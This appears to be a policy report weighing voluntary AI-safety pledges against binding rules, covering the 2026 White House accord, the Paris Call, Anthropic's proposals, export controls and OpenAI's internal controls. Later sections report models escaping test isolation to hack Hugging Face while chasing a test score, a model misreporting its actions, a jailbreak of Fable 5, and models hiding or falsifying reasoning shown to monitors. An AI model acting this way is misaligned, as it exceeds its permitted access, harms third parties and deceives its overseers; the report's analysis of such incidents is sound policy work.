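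Companies also define the same danger differently. A model crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. A model crossed OpenAI's High threshold if it gave a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A model that helped a novice make a known pathogen but not spread it might therefore cross only OpenAI's threshold. Microsoft used four risk levels, and rated a model that gave an expert some help with a known weapon as only medium risk.

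METR found that the frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. Fewer cover a model that deceives its developer or copies itself to other servers. A company can therefore follow its framework and still have no written rule for a danger it faces.

### From the 2023 pledges to the September accord

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would have both staff and outsiders test their models before release and would protect unreleased model weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. The Seoul pledge went further by requiring each company to write down what it would treat as dangerous.

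The next large American pledge came on 29 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the document was two pages long, including a page of signatures. Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, which both had safety frameworks, did not sign.

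Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to take four steps:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
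3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The wording about hacking followed several incidents at the signatories' companies. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

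The companies already followed or had promised some of the accord's steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's main addition was a more definite arrangement for checking compliance. Every framework that METR studied had some provision for accountability, but the accord commits all six companies to the same chain of checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

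The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but they set no date for this and no test of whether the voluntary version had failed. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete.

None of the four steps includes a capability threshold or specifies when a company should withhold, restrict or delay a model. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so they could approve every control at a company about to make a reckless release. Their reports go to the board committee, and the steps don't require the company to publish them.

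The White House announced no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, with a committee of about ten people. In December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines for the four steps. However, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one.

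### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) as the original endorsers. It remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI.

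According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Neither xAI nor Nvidia appears on the lists, so of the six companies in the September accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI made both sets of promises.

The Paris signatories promised more openness than the accord requires. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard, comparable format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that could let them refuse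 it.

The declaration also gives governments a larger role. Signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This amounts to a promise to obey whatever standards a country has, so it has little content in countries that have none. The declaration sets no common limit on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

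### The arguments for self-regulation

Supporters of voluntary measures can point to how quickly companies can act. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April without waiting for a law, and six competitors agreed on the September accord while Congress was deadlocked. But the accord didn't require immediate action, since its first deadlines fell three months or more after the signing. Duball also notes that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, so some of the delay in Congress was a political choice and doesn't show that law must always be too slow.

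Developers also know their models better than anyone else does. Trump used this argument to defend self-policing, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to come in and examine such complex systems. But outsiders have done so when developers let them in. SecureBio, for instance, needed only four days to find and report the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological refusals. Outsiders' usual problem is getting access, which developers can refuse. Developers also gain the most from judging their own models safe. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which came a month after the company signed the Paris Call, proposes that governments build on the industry's testing methods but make their own tests of the most advanced models mandatory before release.

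A company can rewrite its policy within weeks of learning about a new danger, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a statute. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. This flexibility is valuable because a test can become too easy within a year. It is also the easiest way to escape a commitment, because a company can weaken a threshold just as its newest model approaches it. Outsiders would then have to work out whether the company had learned something or just wanted to release the model. A promise to give notice of changes and explain them would help, but the company would still make the final decision.

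Trump pressed the argument about competition with China hardest. He described a race with a winner and a loser, and no "second place", and said the government would never stifle a technology in which the United States was "leading by a lot". On this view, binding rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. But a restriction delays a company and reduces its sales just as much whether it comes from a promise or a statute. A promise is less of a burden only if the company can abandon it when a rival catches up, which is when the public would most need the company to keep it. A law would at least apply to all American competitors. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions.

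The danger of writing the wrong rules into law is harder to dismiss. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reviews an essay in which Amodei warned that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is changing fast. Frazier, a law scholar, gives the example of bills in Utah and Washington that would make companies remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI companion. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them along with more important warnings. Frazier adds that many such state laws do too little to support gathering evidence about their effects and lack a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Bad rules can also protect large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than start-ups can.

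Sunset clauses and better evidence would fix much of what Frazier objects to, so the objections mainly support writing laws carefully. Frazier would let companies use ordinary AI without asking permission and reserve regulation for proven risks at the frontier. A model that has found thousands of zero-days probably qualifies as one. Amodei likewise called for both voluntary action by companies and government action that binds everyone. Waiting for proof is also risky, because some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, might be proven only when the disaster happens.

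Supporters differ on how much the September accord achieves. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with freedom to innovate, including freedom to improve safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents.

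### Procedures and release decisions

A voluntary commitment about a single model can specify whether the company will release it. In April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. That commitment was clear, and anyone could check whether Anthropic kept it. Frameworks and accords have to cover models that nobody has built yet, so they mostly describe how a company will make release decisions.

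Suppose that the internal controls of a company in the September accord detect that its new model can write working attacks on hospital software. The company's internal team and its auditor confirm that the controls work, and the board committee receives their reports. The accord doesn't specify what the directors should do next, so the company could withhold the model, give it to 200 defenders or sell it to everyone behind classifiers, and claim to have kept its word in each case. The accord is still useful because it makes the company less likely to overlook the danger or hide it from its own directors.

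One day before the signing, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its authority and misreporting its actions, which shows that a company can also do more than its written rules require. OpenAI's framework, as METR described it in December 2025, covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, none of which obviously includes such behaviour. Supporters can take this as evidence that good judgment matters more than precise rules. But if no rule required the decision, OpenAI could decide differently about a later model with the same faults.

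A pledge could leave less to the company's judgment if it set a measurable threshold and a fixed consequence, and had someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Meta has promised a fixed consequence, stopping development, but Meta itself judges whether it can reduce the risk. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

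More precise pledges would leave companies with less of the flexibility that supporters value. A promise never to sell a model that can write zero-day exploits would have kept Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra from the public however good their safeguards were. Supporters can reasonably reply that a pledge should set the procedure and leave the decision to informed judgment. Outsiders would then need to see the test results and the reasons for each release, which the Paris Call partly provides and the September accord does not.

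## The case for binding rules

Two experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but objected that the public had to rely on the company to make it. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the decision was "great news" but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies", with enforceable boundaries.

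One developer's restraint does not restrain the others. If OpenAI withholds a model and a rival releases one with the same fault, OpenAI loses the sales and the public still faces the danger. Anthropic raised this problem in the system card for Mythos Preview, finding it "alarming" that the world was moving rapidly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms "across the industry as a whole". The law firm CMS quotes the passage in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

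Outsiders also cannot check the decision. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by saying the model failed to stay within its authority. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's in London, said that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They wanted the government to set the standards, independent auditors to examine every advanced model, and states to remain free to go further.

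The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to sell also collects the revenue from it. This conflict of interest does not always lead to a bad decision, as OpenAI showed when it gave up revenue in September. But Baronchelli pointed out that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that people debate the same question about AI.

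### Amodei's proposal

One of the most detailed proposals for binding rules came from Anthropic, which would have to obey them. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why the company had previously supported only transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Amodei thinks that Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty for cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon follow.

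Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers would be either an agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. Amodei adds that much more powerful models might one day need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials.

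Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would have to:

- publish a safety framework, and certify every year that it has followed it;
- publish a system card with each major release and a risk report at least every six months;
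- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
- give an independent evaluator its unredacted reports and access to its most capable models.

The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's risk assessment. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue.

Anthropic was less definite about how to block a model and offered legislators several options. An agency could act if the developer had not completed its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant remaining risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from further releases until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. To prevent abuse, legislators could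 require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

Under most of these conditions, the agency would only have to show that the developer had not done the work needed to find out whether a model was dangerous, not that the model was dangerous. This is the main advantage over a system in which officials must prove harm, because the developer holds most of the evidence. But the framework is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, whereas Anthropic's agency would mostly review reports that developers publish at release or twice a year.

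Even so, the proposal went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the main difference between the two is that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

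### What existing laws require

The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. CMS explains that developers who have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before putting such a model on the European market. They may sell it only if they find the risk acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the underlying law, the AI Act, apply either way.

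Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, for example if they refuse to let it evaluate a model. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. European law therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer before release, but the developer is the first to judge its own evidence, and the Commission does not have to approve the model before it goes on sale.

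CMS doubted that the Act covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic could probably have relied on an exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. CMS also found it unclear whether the Act would apply if someone hacked European systems with a model that Europeans could not use. A developer might therefore avoid the rules by restricting a model's release, even if the model could still do damage in Europe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, deals with this more directly. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines deployment to include making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That definition would cover giving companies a restricted model to scan their own software.

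California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. But CMS points out that the law does not explicitly forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and that it caps fines at $1 million per violation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills had made little progress by June 2026, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. Such laws can stop a company from abandoning its current practices, but they add little if those practices are inadequate.

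### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the bill was considerably weaker on blocking models than the framework's strongest options.

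Under Anthropic's AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could not block a model itself, but would have to make its own case to a federal court. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result.

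In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act and found the draft weaker in two main ways. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. In June Anthropic had warned that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and had suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, but its draft did not require either.

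The second weakness was the burden of proof. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft also required the risk to be imminent, but a model that teaches people to make a pathogen might not cause an attack for months. By the time officials could show that an attack was near, many people might already have the instructions.

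The draft would also override some state AI laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them. Hashim did say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence of the draft bill by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that its damage threshold came from California law. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. He promised to revise the section on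 state laws.

Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI, unlike most workplace accidents, might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company, and that a department relying on it would struggle to meet the draft's burden of proof.

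### The bills in the Senate

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models before they could cause harm, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care usually lets courts hold a company responsible for carelessness after somebody has been harmed. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

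On the day six companies signed the voluntary September accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill requiring safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He requested unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The defeat is therefore little evidence of how many senators supported the bill.

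Some supporters of regulation have reasons to oppose particular bills. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Bullock judged the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But Bullock thought the bill as written would do more harm than good because it would have overridden so many state laws.

### The June export-control order

The US government had already shown in June that it could take a model off the market without a new law. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive that cited national security. The directive required the company to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

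The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) records that the replies stopped at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the letter.

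The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Under these controls, giving a foreign employee access can count as an export even inside the United States. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software might therefore need to know the nationality of everyone who could access the model through it, including contractors.

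A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the directive. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic thought that the flaws were minor and that other models on sale could find them too. It also argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases.

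Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's later tests supported the technical objection. It reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company ran these tests itself, but government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic said they agreed that both versions of the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

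### The terms of return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

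Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, devote staff and computing capacity to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

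The order achieved some of what critics of voluntary measures want. Anthropic could not ignore it, and within three weeks it had closed the bypass and accepted closer government testing. But if other models could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown, taking Fable 5 offline did little to protect the public in the meantime.

The order also did not fit the danger. On its face it did not restrict American users, though an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was also a weak reason to shut off access to Mythos 5, which had gone only to selected defenders and already had some of its cyber safeguards removed. The other models that could reproduce the result stayed on sale.

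### The request to OpenAI

About two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". According to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy.

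Acting before release avoided the sudden loss of service that Anthropic's customers had suffered, and OpenAI's wider release followed in July. But OpenAI did not publish the terms, and most of what outsiders learned came from unnamed sources and Altman's remarks to staff. A security company that wanted GPT-5.6 could not know what it had to show, or how to appeal if officials refused. OpenAI was formally free to decline, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

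The table compares these two interventions with the laws and proposals.

| Measure | What someone must show | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer has assessed and reduced catastrophic risks | The developer | Before release |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer has found the risk acceptable | The developer, then the Commission if it investigates | Before release, with checks possible later |
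| Anthropic's June framework | The developer has completed its reports and independent evaluation, with no significant catastrophic risk remaining | An agency, possibly through a court | Mostly at or after release |
| Anthropic's October draft | The government has proved an imminent risk of mass harm | A federal court | Before or after release |
| Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No published test | The Commerce Department | Three days after release |
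| Request about GPT-5.6 | No published test | The administration, for each customer | Before general release |

### Whether state power improves on company discretion

In both June cases, officials replaced the company's private judgement with their own. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, notes that the White House's own framework for reviewing models before release was voluntary. A company could therefore take part in the official review and still not know whether the government would let it sell the model.

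These cases are good evidence against unwritten state power but weaker evidence against a law with clear tests. Mowshowitz considered the treatment of Fable 5 "terrible" and ad hoc, and thought it had permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. But Mowshowitz still wanted the government to be able to act first, through a formal mechanism that a company could quickly challenge in court. Under such a law, Anthropic could have shown a judge the results from the other models. If the judge had agreed, the shutdown might have lasted days instead of weeks.

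Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would almost certainly have lost, because a bypass that revealed minor flaws fell far short of an imminent billion-dollar disaster. The draft would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June, but the same burden of proof might protect a developer whose model really was dangerous. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it.

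A new law might not prevent another such order. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it would leave export controls and the government's other national-security powers in place. If Cimino is right, officials who expected to lose in court could use export controls instead. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the older powers as well as create a new one.

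Officials may also use their power for reasons unrelated to a model's safety. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. This history supports Amodei's demand that a blocking power cover only four named risks and include protections against political favouritism. It is also a reason to doubt that any government would respect those limits when it wanted something else from the company.

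Binding rules also carry a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage. Barez, who supports independent oversight, raised this risk while discussing how outside evaluators should work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that a captured regulator might approve only a small number of models. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to secure its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds in the June framework partly answer that charge because they would exempt most start-ups, but they would also exempt a start-up that trained a dangerous model on a small budget.

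The October draft shows how regulatory capture can happen without anyone excluding competitors. Anthropic had the expertise to write a bill and a commercial interest in its contents, and the text that reached Congress lacked the protections against lenient evaluators. Leaving release decisions to developers does not solve this problem, because each company then writes and applies its own rules. Critics can at least attack the text of a public bill, and Anthropic promised revisions within days of the leak.

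Amodei acknowledges the objection that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, so their rules end up burdensome and ineffective. The June order seems to illustrate this, since the government reacted strongly to a result that weaker models could reproduce. But the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, also includes CAISI, whose researchers later tested the safeguards. A law could require the department to obtain and publish its own testers' opinion before it acts, or within a few days in an emergency.

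A regulator also needs less expertise if the developer has to supply the proof. The regulator can reject an evaluation because the testers had too little time, for instance, without understanding the model as well as its developer does. Someone still has to judge the difficult cases, and Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests funding one through government grants or a common industry fund, so that evaluators don't depend on the developer they assess.

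Regulators also lack an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown would probably have scored low on the first measure. A published scale could have given officials a reason to leave the model on sale, or required them to explain why they disagreed. But the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to assess, so before using it, a government would need its own experts to decide which scores justify a shutdown.

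## The case that limiting release is not enough

Most of the remedies discussed so far control what outsiders can do with a model, but a model can do harm before any outsider has it. Developers let models act on real computers during training, set them hacking tasks to measure their skill, and give them to staff for everyday work. Some critics therefore want stricter controls inside the company. Others want developers to slow down, or not to train certain models.

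### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and set up controls to isolate them. The models got past those controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and were trying to raise their score on the test.

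OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe case of its kind that the company had found. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. Limiting release could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was already withholding that model. Developers also have to test a model's hacking skills to learn whether it is dangerous enough to restrict, and in this case the harm happened during the test.

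Better isolation might prevent incidents in hacking tests, but a model has also got around its isolation during ordinary training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* traces similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta to tests involving one security firm, Irregular. But on 20 September, an OpenAI model that was training on search tasks found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This did far less damage than the July break-in, but it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

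### OpenAI's pauses and new requirements

OpenAI announced its first set of changes on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

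SecurityWeek describes the monitoring that OpenAI introduced at the same time. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything unusual to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. A serious alert goes to security and research staff, who must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

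The September escape tested this system. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, five times as long as the August rule allowed for a serious alert. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

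OpenAI set out its revised requirements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards between stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation, monitoring of all activity, automatic pause if the model reaches the internet |
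| Use by employees | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | Alignment tests beforehand, misuse classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | Customers and whatever systems they connect | Further safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, investigation of misuse afterwards |

A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have saved little time in September, when the delay came before anyone gave the order. The automatic pause is more relevant because it doesn't require a human decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolation was impossible to breach. OpenAI keeps testing it by having teams of its own models try to escape.

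OpenAI gave three reasons for controlling research tightly, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Research models have not finished the safety training and reviews that a release requires. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves a huge number of actions that no person looks at individually. For these reasons, a model can be more dangerous before its release than after.

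In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

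These requirements move the controls to the point where the July break-in happened. But OpenAI wrote them, its advisory group may review the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. California's attorney general has asked a court to order safeguards instead, in a lawsuit over at least 80 alleged escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

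On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said recent models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

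The sources described two technical problems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating, including by evading safeguards. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning or write a false version for the monitors to read. This directly threatens the new requirements, because OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on that written reasoning.

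Some staff wanted to stop training new models. Others proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use and never releasing them. The companies could still sell products for business, science or mathematics that drew on these models without giving customers broad access to them, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026).

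An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to its new requirements, which it said could slow releases.

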